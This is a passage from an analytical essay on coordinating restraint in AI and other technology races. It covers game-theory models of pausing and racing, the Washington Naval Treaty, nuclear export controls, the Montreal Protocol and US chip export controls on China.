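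The claim about substitutes is better supported. Nuclear weapons were a much stronger deterrent than gas, and armies had plenty of conventional explosives for the battlefield. The case of chemical weapons is good evidence that major powers will let inspectors examine a weapon they once thought worth building in bulk, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would give up something on which they believed their survival depended.

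The objection is also difficult to test. A country with nuclear weapons can substitute them for almost any other weapon, so since 1945 the main technology without a substitute has been nuclear weapons themselves. People may also infer that a weapon was never very useful from the fact that states gave it up. One important failure and a handful of ambiguous cases are a reason for pessimism, but they do not establish a general rule.

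Substitutes can also be political. Many smaller states have gone without nuclear weapons partly because a powerful ally promised to defend them. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive advanced AI, nuclear-armed states already have another way to protect themselves, and could accept limits on AI at less risk than the objection suggests. They might still find it hard to give up AI's economic benefits.

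### Shared fear of accidents

States may have a selfish reason to stop developing a technology if they could lose control of it and suffer the consequences themselves. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can either pause or race to build AI far more capable than people. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none.

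A simplified calculation with their figures gives a sense of how much a state must fear a catastrophe before it will pause. Let winning safely be worth 1 and a catastrophe be worth −*C*. A state certain to win if it races can expect 0.85 − 0.15*C*. If pausing means losing and getting nothing, the state will pause only if *C* is above about 5.7, which means it considers a catastrophe nearly six times as bad as a safe win is good. If the loser would still get 0.3, the threshold falls to about 3.7. Rivals can therefore make a pause more likely by making defeat less terrible, as well as by taking the danger more seriously.

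In the full model, both states pause if they fear a catastrophe enough. At somewhat lower levels of fear, both may prefer a joint pause but race because neither trusts the other. The leader may also pause while the follower keeps going, hoping to overtake it. The temptation to race is greatest when the two are almost level, because cutting corners on safety can then decide who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore worry that agreements imposing equal limits could intensify a race by keeping competitors close together.

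Fear can support coordination only if governments share it, and they may disagree about the risk. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing, but much of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, which do not show what a government would give up if it thought it was about to win.

Secrecy can weaken a pause even when both sides are afraid. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies whose new capabilities stay hidden from rivals for a time. The longer they stay hidden, the bigger the lead a company can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break an agreement. Poor information can also make a race more dangerous. According to *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), an actor that overestimates its rival may put too much into performance and too little into safety, while one that learns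 it is far behind may drop out.

### Sharing benefits in return for restraint

A leader could instead give its rival a reason to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a deal in which the follower stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so its lead stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The follower gets useful technology without paying for the research, and both sides face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. The deal is based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers states help with civilian nuclear technology if they give up nuclear weapons.

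Sharing knowledge can work where money would not. If the leader made regular payments, it could stop paying once the follower had fallen too far behind to catch up, and the follower, expecting this, would refuse the deal. If the leader made a single large payment, the follower could take the money and keep racing. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough that its threat to resume racing remains credible.

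Whether the deal works depends on the size of the lead. In one of Stafford and Trager's high-stakes examples, it works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the follower would rather try to overtake. With a lead of three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it has no reason to share. The range of leads that allow a deal depends on the value of ordinary discoveries along the way. If they are worth little, a follower far enough behind may stay out of the race, but if they are worth too much, both sides will race whatever the gap.

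Governments would find it hard to apply such a precise condition, because knowledge does not come in equal units. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that people cannot simply hand knowledge over, because the recipient also needs a way to interpret the evidence behind it. The leader might share knowledge that is less useful than it seems, or accidentally help its rival with the forbidden technology. However, Stafford and Trager find that a deal can survive imperfect monitoring.

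A bigger problem is that the leader still gets the decisive technology, which leaves the follower with a lasting loss. The deal can prevent a dangerous race, but it does not stop the leader from exploiting its victory. In the model, the follower's only alternative is to do its own research, but a real state could also attack. In the earlier example, B would accept sharing only if it expected to keep at least 40 after A had the technology.

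### Demonstrated restraint

A leading state might therefore try to convince others that it would not use a decisive advantage against them. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could do this if it developed very powerful AI first.

The most familiar method is a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. The promise is credible only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain, which is 30 in the example above. Embarrassment is unlikely to be that large a penalty. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries may no longer be strong enough to do so. Spending money now to show good intentions does not help either, because an aggressive government would be willing to spend it too. It has even more to gain from avoiding an attack until it is ready.

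A stronger way for a state to back a promise is to give somebody else control over something valuable. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But AI might make the United States so rich that losing the chips would matter little, or so powerful that it could take them back.

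Patell and Guest also consider making exploitation physically difficult, for example with weapons that can fire only after an attack. Rivals would need to know that the restrictions worked and that no unrestricted weapons existed. Even then, the AI could help design new unrestricted weapons. The government could also change. A sincere promise from today's leaders is weak evidence of how their successors would behave, or how the same leaders would behave with far more power.

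These measures are weakest when a rival is sure that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. They look more promising when the rival is uncertain. Suppose the rival, B, thinks the technology has a 50 percent chance of working, and that the leader, A, would be 80 percent likely to exploit it if it did. The overall chance of exploitation is 40 percent, which is enough for B to prefer conflict. If A's efforts reduce the 80 percent to 60, the overall chance falls to 30 percent and B prefers to wait. The reassurance may only need to last until B can develop the technology itself or find another way to restore the balance.

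## How a small group of leading actors can set the pace

A leader can slow down alone, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but only for as long as its lead lasts. To slow down for longer, it needs the actors close behind it to slow down too. An agreement to do so is easier to reach and keep when it involves only a few actors.

The economist Mancur Olson gave one reason in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group shares a benefit, each member bears the full burden of its own effort but gets only part of the gain. Suppose one country loses 30 through restraint, which produces 100 in benefits that the group shares equally. In a group of two, each country would get back 50 from its own restraint, so it would hold back even without a deal. In a group of ten, it would get back only 10 and would rather leave the effort to others.

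The political scientist Kenneth Oye argued in 1985 that large numbers also make agreements harder to enforce when no higher authority can do it. Somebody has to notice a violation and work out who is responsible, and while two parties need to watch only each other, twenty parties form 190 pairs. Punishment is also harder to target. The usual response to cheating on an arms agreement is to start building weapons again. Between two rivals, this mainly hurts the cheater, but in a larger group it also threatens members that kept their word, and they may start building too.

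### How much delay a group can gain

A small group leaves more outsiders free to carry on, which limits the delay it can achieve. Suppose five actors would develop a capability after 24, 27, 31, 40 and 60 months if nobody held back. Those at the front agree to stop for *d* months and then resume at their old speed. If the leader is among them, the capability's first arrival is delayed by *d* months or by the gap between the leader and the first outsider, whichever is shorter.

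With a wait of 24 months, the results are:

| Who waits | First member arrives (month) | First outsider arrives (month) | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first actor | 48 | 27 | 3 |
| The first two | 48 | 31 | 7 |
| The first three | 48 | 40 | 16 |
| The first four | 48 | 60 | 24 |

Adding the fifth actor would add no delay unless the pause lasted longer than 36 months. Leaving out an actor near the front matters much more. If the second actor refuses to join, the capability arrives after 27 months even if everyone else waits.

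The fourth actor has a strong reason to stay out. If the first three wait without it, it arrives first, eight months before any of them. If it joins, it arrives after 64 months, behind the fifth actor. The others may have to offer it something in return for joining. A wider group is also more likely to have the uneven capacities that Rabitz thinks make early agreement difficult.

Even without outsiders, a pause can delay a technology by less time than the pause lasts, because members may keep accumulating chips while their research is on hold. Gan models a leader that would need 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the leader pauses for 36 months at the start, it has so much more compute when it resumes that it finishes in under four months, so the pause delays the result by less than 22 months. An agreement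 that also limited the supply of chips would preserve more of the delay.

### When outsiders slow down or speed up

The example assumes that outsiders keep to their original dates, but many learn from the leaders and so slow down when the leaders stop. Gan divides a follower's progress into its own research and what it learns from the leader. The follower learns less from the leader as it gets closer, because there is less left to copy.

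In the simplest version of Gan's model, a follower takes (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u* times the original lead to catch up after the leader stops, where *u* is the ratio of the follower's copied progress to its own progress when the leader stops. If half of the follower's progress comes from copying, *u* is 1 and closing a six-month lead takes about eight months. If four-fifths comes from copying, *u* is 4 and closing the same lead takes about twelve months.

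Gan's main scenario uses a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and were not measured. From them, Gan calculates that copying must supply 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. If catching up did take twice as long as the original lag, three members that paused just short of the capability could gain the full 24 months instead of 16.

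Outsiders may also speed up when they see a chance to win. If the fourth actor responded to a three-member pause by finishing after 34 months instead of 40, the pause would gain only 10 months. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers played rival companies and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. The player with the most development steps at the end won, and falling behind led players to take more risks. An anonymous game is weak evidence about governments, but there are historical parallels.

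*Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* describes a missile race from the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States responded by building faster. By 1961 it had 40 of these missiles, while the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

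In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. The outsiders most likely to shorten a pause are therefore hostile ones with strong research of their own. Outsiders that mostly copy the leaders are less of a problem, at least while the leaders keep their existing work secure.

### A model of racing teams

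Competition can make a technology more dangerous as well as speed up its arrival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

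A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures enmity. When it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high *μ* means that capability matters more than cutting corners. With *μ* at 2 and *e* at 1, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
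| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The number of teams matters because a team that cuts corners takes an extra risk in every case where it would have won anyway. If nobody knows who is ahead, each of two teams would win half the time, while each of five would win only a fifth of the time and so has less to lose by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. Reducing enmity also helps, and halving it cuts the chance of disaster from 42 to 23 percent when two teams know each other's capabilities.

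As an exception, adding teams can reduce the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With *μ* at 10 and *e* at 1, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent. In this case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Knowing rivals' progress is dangerous in the model because a leader that sees someone close behind has a reason to cut corners. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* generalises the model by letting a team that is behind still win. If even a small lead almost guarantees a win, the race is riskier when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. Otherwise, knowing everyone's capability tends to make the race safer, because rivals that discover they are far apart compete less.

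Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, make a more basic criticism. Teams in the original model choose their safety level once, so they cannot respond to what others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. If each can immediately see the other stop, neither goes beyond a certain point, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will stop too. If they learn of each other's decisions too slowly, both may continue until a disaster occurs.

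Faster news is not always better, though, because when the companies trust each other only moderately, it can tempt each of them to wait for proof that the other has stopped first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same economists, models companies that can pause and resume. A company that is clearly ahead may race to a chosen level of risk and then pause until safety research or its rival catches up. The rival keeps racing during the pause.

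Together, these models suggest that a small group benefits more from proof that its members have paused than from a detailed ranking of their abilities.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a good test of the small-group argument because it limited the most powerful weapons of its day, which only a few countries could build. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their capital ships (battleships and the faster but less heavily armoured battlecruisers). The treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of replacement ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of about 5:5:3:1.7:1.7. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

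The parties also agreed to start no new capital ships for ten years from November 1921, with a few exceptions. Britain could build two, for example, and France and Italy could begin some replacements from 1927. The three largest navies had to dispose of their surplus ships, including unfinished ones. They had six months to make each ship unfit for war and another year to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target. The treaty called for scrapping more than 1.6 million tons in all, according to *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, a presentation by the wargame publisher Admiralty Trilogy.

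Outsiders posed little threat to the agreement. The 1919 peace treaty already restricted Germany's navy, and few other countries could build a modern battleship. The five powers also promised not to transfer warships to foreign navies or build outsiders any ships that exceeded the treaty's limits. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) adds that capital ships were slow to build and hard to hide, so governments could check the limits without inspectors. The great powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any.

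Japan had good reasons to accept a lower limit. It began the talks with 55 percent as many capital ships as the United States and a GDP only 18 percent as large, according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*. A 60 percent ratio was probably better than it could expect from an unrestricted arms race. The head of its delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, recognised that a deal would also shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The United States also gave up the right to fortify Guam, which the history site Weapons and Warfare describes as a concession in return for Japan accepting the ratio.

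The limits led navies to shift effort into other ships. The treaty capped cruisers, which are smaller than battleships, at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit their number. Navies responded by building cruisers of the maximum size and gun caliber allowed. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan signed another treaty in London that limited their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*. The five powers also extended the pause on new battleships to the end of 1936, again with exceptions for France and Italy.

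Aircraft carriers benefited too. The treaty limited their total tonnage but allowed each country to convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Carriers under 10,000 tons did not count towards the total, so Japan designed a small one, *Ryūjō*, to use this exemption. The London treaty ended the exemption in 1930.

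The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *When Naval Limits Increased Military Power* argues that the treaty strengthened its signatories' navies by making them put carriers ahead of battleships. This is partly right. Navies had already begun building carriers and would have wanted more as aircraft improved, but the treaty gave them large, fast hulls sooner than they would probably have paid for new ones.

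The system ended because Japan left. In 1921, the chief naval aide to Japan's delegation had represented officers who considered war with the United States inevitable and wanted to prepare for it as fully as possible. Such officers gained influence in the 1930s, especially after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. Japan demanded equality with the countries that had the two largest navies, and they refused. In December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice, which ended the treaty for everyone at the end of 1936. Two years suited a treaty on ships, which took years to build. Finke recommends only four months for an agreement on AI, so that members could respond if an outsider began building a large data centre.

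The treaty probably delayed the largest battleships by a few years to fifteen years. The United States, Britain and Japan began no battleships for almost fifteen years, apart from two Britain was allowed. In 1921 the United States was building six of about 43,000 tons each, and it scrapped all of them. No navy completed a battleship of that size until about 1940. If the American ships had entered service in the mid-1920s as planned, the delay was about fifteen years. The delay was shorter if tight budgets would have led governments to cancel or postpone the ships anyway.

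The treaty delayed battleships more than it delayed naval power as a whole. It steered money and engineering towards cruisers and carriers, and carriers replaced battleships as the most important warships in the Second World War. A group that limits today's strongest weapon can therefore hasten the development of its replacement.

### Whether leaders will agree

A pause that keeps everyone in the same order weakens the objection that leaders have the least reason to agree because they gain most from continuing. In the worked example, when four actors wait, the first actor still finishes first but gets the benefits two years later. The fourth actor gives up more, because it could have finished first by staying out.

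The naval case fits this pattern. The United States and Britain kept their advantage over Japan while spending less on battleships, and it was Japan that left. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a counterexample because the leader withdrew.

As in Roussel and colleagues' model, fear of a catastrophe can also persuade a leader to hold back. In Carlsmith's example, a country that rushes to build superhuman AI while its rival holds back has a 50 percent chance of causing human extinction and a 50 percent chance of leading the world. If neither rushes, the risk is 10 percent and the two share influence. If leading the world is worth 1 and extinction 0, rushing is worth 0.5, so the leader prefers a joint slowdown when sharing influence is worth more than about 0.56. If the leader thinks rushing carries only a 15 percent risk, sharing has to be worth more than 0.94, which makes the leader much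 harder to persuade. Carlsmith puts the risk at 60 percent if the rival builds the technology first, so a leader that expects the rival to rush has a reason to rush too.

In Gan's model, the leader has some reason to pause even alone. In an illustrative scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race and 29 percent if the leader pauses for a year to work on safety. A one-year joint pause lowers it only to 27 percent, but the two countries can pause for longer together than the leader can alone, and a two-year joint pause lowers it to 7 percent. These figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger for both. If each has to get through the danger separately, the risk after a two-year joint pause is 79 percent, largely because the follower puts less work into safety. The leader would then need its rival to adopt better safety practices as well as to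 wait.

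## Bottlenecks that let a few suppliers restrain many users

A small group gains little by pausing for longer than outsiders need to catch up, so it helps if the group can slow them down, usually by withholding something they need. This works best when the thing is a bottleneck, meaning that few actors can supply it, nothing else does nearly the same job, and a buyer who loses access needs a long time to replace it. Steel is not a bottleneck because dozens of countries make it. Even a part with only one maker isn't a bottleneck if any good workshop could copy it in a month.

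Withholding a bottleneck input delays an excluded actor by roughly the time it needs to replace the input or obtain it illicitly, whichever is quicker. If a country would need ten years to build its own machine but could smuggle in enough machines in four, the controls would delay it by four years. If smuggling were impossible but the country had started work on its own machine seven years before the ban, the delay would be three years. Even when some smuggling succeeds, controls can still delay a project that needs large quantities. A country that needs 100,000 chips and can smuggle 25,000 a year has to wait four years, or two if better algorithms halve the number it needs.

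These restrictions lengthen the follower lag, so the suppliers can pause for longer. In the earlier example with five actors, export controls that held the fourth back by a year would have let the first three gain the full 24 months from their pause instead of 16. If the suppliers carry on, the restrictions do not delay the technology's first arrival.

### Nuclear exports

The hardest step in making a nuclear weapon is producing the explosive material, as Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) explain in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. This means either extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel or enriching uranium, which raises the share of the isotope that can sustain an explosion. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier molecules collect near the wall. A plant passes the gas through many centrifuges in turn.

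India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using technology it had received for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's own history (2026). In 1978 they published a list of goods designed for nuclear use. A government selling anything on the list must first get formal assurances from the buyer's government. Since 1992, the members have also required most buyers to accept international inspection of all their nuclear activities. That year they added a second list, of dual-use goods, after learning that Iraq had bought unlisted industrial equipment and used it to make items on the first list.

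The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 participating governments. Like the Australia Group, it agrees on its control lists by consensus and leaves licensing decisions to each government. When a government refuses a dual-use sale, it notifies the others, and they promise to consult it before approving a similar sale. This makes it harder for a buyer to obtain an item by trying one supplier after another. The group can also make exceptions, as it did in 2008 when it agreed to allow civilian nuclear trade with India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

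Abdul Qadeer Khan, the founder of Pakistan's centrifuge programme, evaded export controls for almost three decades. In *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, Albright and Hinderstein (2006) describe how Khan took centrifuge information from Europe in the 1970s and bought parts that Pakistan could not make. His network later sold to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and its designs and sample parts let Iran skip many difficult research steps. Braun and Chyba regard this kind of trade among newer nuclear states as a strong challenge to supplier controls, because the original suppliers no longer have to take part.

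Libya placed the largest order with A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network. In the late 1990s it asked for 10,000 advanced centrifuges, enough to produce material for more than ten bombs a year. Each machine had about 100 different components, so the network needed roughly a million parts. It used workshops in countries such as Malaysia, which was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had capable factories but little experience with nuclear goods. Many of the manufacturers did not know what they were making. Most of the shipments went through Dubai, where customs officials made few checks. Turkey and South Africa belonged to the group but enforced its rules badly. Their membership helped the network, because other members sold to companies there with little checking of who would use the goods.

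In October 2003, Western intelligence agencies diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, but missed some Turkish parts that were also on board. When Libya gave up its programme that December, six years after its first large purchase, it still could not assemble one complete advanced centrifuge from the parts it had ordered. Albright and Hinderstein think Libya could have been producing significant amounts of bomb material by the late 2000s if nobody had exposed the black-market network supplying it. Even then, it would have needed about a decade, despite having plenty of money and an unusually good supplier.

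The Suppliers Group responded in 2004 by agreeing that governments should be able to block unlisted goods that might go to a weapons programme. The UN Security Council also required every state, including those outside the group, to adopt export controls.

The physicist R. Scott Kemp doubts that such reforms can do much. His paper *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) argues that nearly any state can build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or controlled imports. Kemp counted 14 countries that had obtained centrifuges with few people and modest technical resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes his estimate that a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million. By comparison, the American enrichment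 plant at Oak Ridge employed 12,000 people during the Second World War. Kemp told MIT News in *3 Questions* that the technical barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Running a research programme well is still hard, and Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed to do it.

Other researchers think the controls have worked. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that competing suppliers offer buyers better technology on looser terms, and that a cartel can prevent this. Seven states built nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when suppliers competed freely, or about one every four years. Two more did so from 1975 to 1990, or one every eight years, and one did in the 24 years from 1991 to 2014.

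The Suppliers Group was only part of the reason for the slowdown. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and the United States also used sanctions and promises of protection. Bell (2023) concludes that American policies have been successful collectively, so the share due to export controls is uncertain. Gheorghe's trade figures count sales of whole facilities but not component parts, so they miss most of what Khan sold.

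Kemp and Gheorghe can both be largely right. The Suppliers Group made it much harder to buy a complete enrichment plant, which mattered most to countries with weak industries and may have delayed a country like Libya by many years. Sweden and Italy developed centrifuges themselves and stopped short of a bomb for political reasons. The controls may have hardly delayed a country like Sweden. By the three tests, enrichment equipment was a real bottleneck in the 1960s, but by 1990 most industrial countries could replace it fairly quickly.

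### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. A few chemical companies made most CFCs, and the American company DuPont had about a quarter of the market. The original treaty required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. Later amendments required these countries to end almost all use by 1996 and gave developing countries until 2010.

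CFCs passed the first test but failed the other two. The second failure helped, because governments wanted to get rid of the chemicals without taking away refrigerators. Substitutes made a ban much cheaper, and DuPont expected to sell them. But when a state is trying to deny a rival some capability, a good substitute defeats the purpose.

The third failure was a real problem because CFCs are fairly easy to make, and China and India already had factories that they could have expanded. The treaty therefore restricted trade with countries that did not join. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. The treaty also provided for restrictions on importing products containing CFCs from non-members, so a country that stayed out risked losing foreign customers for its refrigerators.

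In 1990 members also set up a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million available if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified it, and annual CFC production fell from about a million tonnes in the late 1980s to almost nothing by 2010.

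There was one large violation. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one type, CFC-11, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found that Chinese foam manufacturers were using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Measurements in South Korea and Japan later traced 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions were back to roughly their 2008–2012 level.

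Illegal producers could easily replace the banned input, and they operated for several years before anyone noticed. The damage was limited because the ozone layer responds to total emissions over decades, and cheating gave no state power over another. The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that trade restrictions and payments can bring outsiders into an agreement, but weak evidence that they could persuade a state to give up something it considers vital to its security.

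### Advanced chips

Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that compute is easier to withhold than the other main inputs to AI, algorithms and data, because people can copy or steal those fairly easily. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. To print their finest patterns, TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Each machine fires a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin a second. The hot tin gives off light with a very short wavelength, and extremely smooth mirrors focus that light onto a silicon wafer.

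EUV machines clearly pass the first and third tests, since ASML and its partners needed about two decades to develop them. They mostly pass the second. Older machines can make fairly advanced chips by exposing each layer several times, but this is slower and produces more faulty chips.

The Netherlands has blocked exports of EUV machines to China since 2019, under pressure from the United States. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. A year later it added more types of equipment and extended the licence requirements to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands restricted some of ASML's better non-EUV machines that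 September. The three countries coordinated these measures without creating a formal supplier group.

American policy on selling finished chips has been less steady. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. The US government blocked it in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Under a rule in force since 15 January 2026, officials consider applications to export such chips case by case rather than refusing them by default. Exporters must certify that American customers have enough supply and must meet conditions on independent testing and remote use, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. American permission does not guarantee sales. In 2025 the Chinese government discouraged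 companies from buying Nvidia's weaker chips, partly to help domestic suppliers.

Chinese companies could also use chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres that other firms owned abroad. Existing American rules did not prevent this. They required a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, as guidance from BIS (2026), the US export control agency, confirmed in May. A new rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that it restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under American arms embargoes, including China.

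The rule also adds licence requirements for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. AI cloud business worth $12.58 billion has been delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of research by the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis. So by early December 2026, Chinese companies could apply to buy H200-class chips but were losing much of their access to better chips abroad.

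Smuggling of restricted chips into China has been substantial. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of SemiAnalysis estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up there. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million chips of Nvidia's 2022 generation. Since 2024, the US Commerce and Justice Departments have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, as part of a wider probe into firms suspected of diverting chips to China.

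China has also made progress in replacing the chips with its own. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. TSMC had begun mass-producing 7-nanometre chips in 2018. SMIC made the processor with older lithography machines imported from ASML.

Replacing the EUV machines is harder. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government-backed team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. SMIC had ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018. If the 2030 date is right, the Dutch ban will have delayed Chinese chips made with EUV by up to about a decade, though probably a few years less, because SMIC would have needed time to learn to use the machine.

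### How far the controls have set China back

Estimates vary widely, partly because people measure different things. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in December 2024 that the ban on EUV machines would leave China 10 to 15 years behind in manufacturing. Fouquet does not advocate the controls, which reduce ASML's sales.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports export controls, estimated in December 2025 that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. He expected the ratio to reach 17 by late 2027. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, favoured more exports and saw a smaller gap. In June 2025 he estimated that China was one and a half to two years behind in chip design and three to six months behind in AI models.

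Amodei, another supporter of the controls, wrote in January 2025 that a leading model from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed about as well as American models 7 to 10 months older. Finke's 2026 estimate of around seven months is similar. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described China as "right behind us" in April 2025 and the next month called the controls a failure, a conclusion in which Nvidia has a strong financial interest.

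China can be ten years behind in lithography but only seven months behind in models because its developers do not need to wait for Chinese EUV machines. They can use smuggled or rented chips, buy weaker ones, connect more of them and learn from published American research. These lags also overstate how much the controls delayed China, since it was already behind in 2022. If its models would have been four months behind without the controls, a seven-month lag would mean a delay of only three months.

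The controls have probably set Chinese chipmaking back by several years and the best Chinese models by months. They may have a larger effect on how many copies of a model China can run. A country with fewer chips can run fewer copies, even when its model is nearly as good, and that matters if states come to rely on large numbers of AI workers. More efficient algorithms reduce this disadvantage, but they also benefit the side with more chips.

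### The cost of using a bottleneck

Withholding an input gives other countries a reason to make it themselves. In 2010 China cut exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, to Japan during a territorial dispute. Japan paid for new mines and processing plants elsewhere, and over the following decade its reliance on China fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent. That is a large drop, but it also shows that even a determined customer may need many years to replace a dominant supplier.

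China subsidised its chip industry long before the American controls and set up a large national investment fund for it in 2014. But its technology companies usually preferred Nvidia's chips, and its chipmakers preferred foreign machines. The controls gave domestic suppliers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years. Supporters of the controls reply that China intended to replace foreign technology anyway, so selling China more of it would have sped up the country's AI progress without ending that effort.

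The best time to use a bottleneck depends on when the delay would be most valuable. If replacing a machine takes ten years after supply is cut off, controls that begin in 2020 are still useful in 2028 but may do little in 2032. But waiting gives buyers time to stockpile. Chinese chipmakers bought large amounts of lithography equipment in 2023 before the new Dutch rules took full effect.

Rivals may control bottlenecks of their own. China refines most of the world's rare earths and tightened its export controls on them in 2025. After Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea that October, each government suspended some of its newest restrictions for a year. Export controls can thus give governments on both sides something to trade in negotiations.

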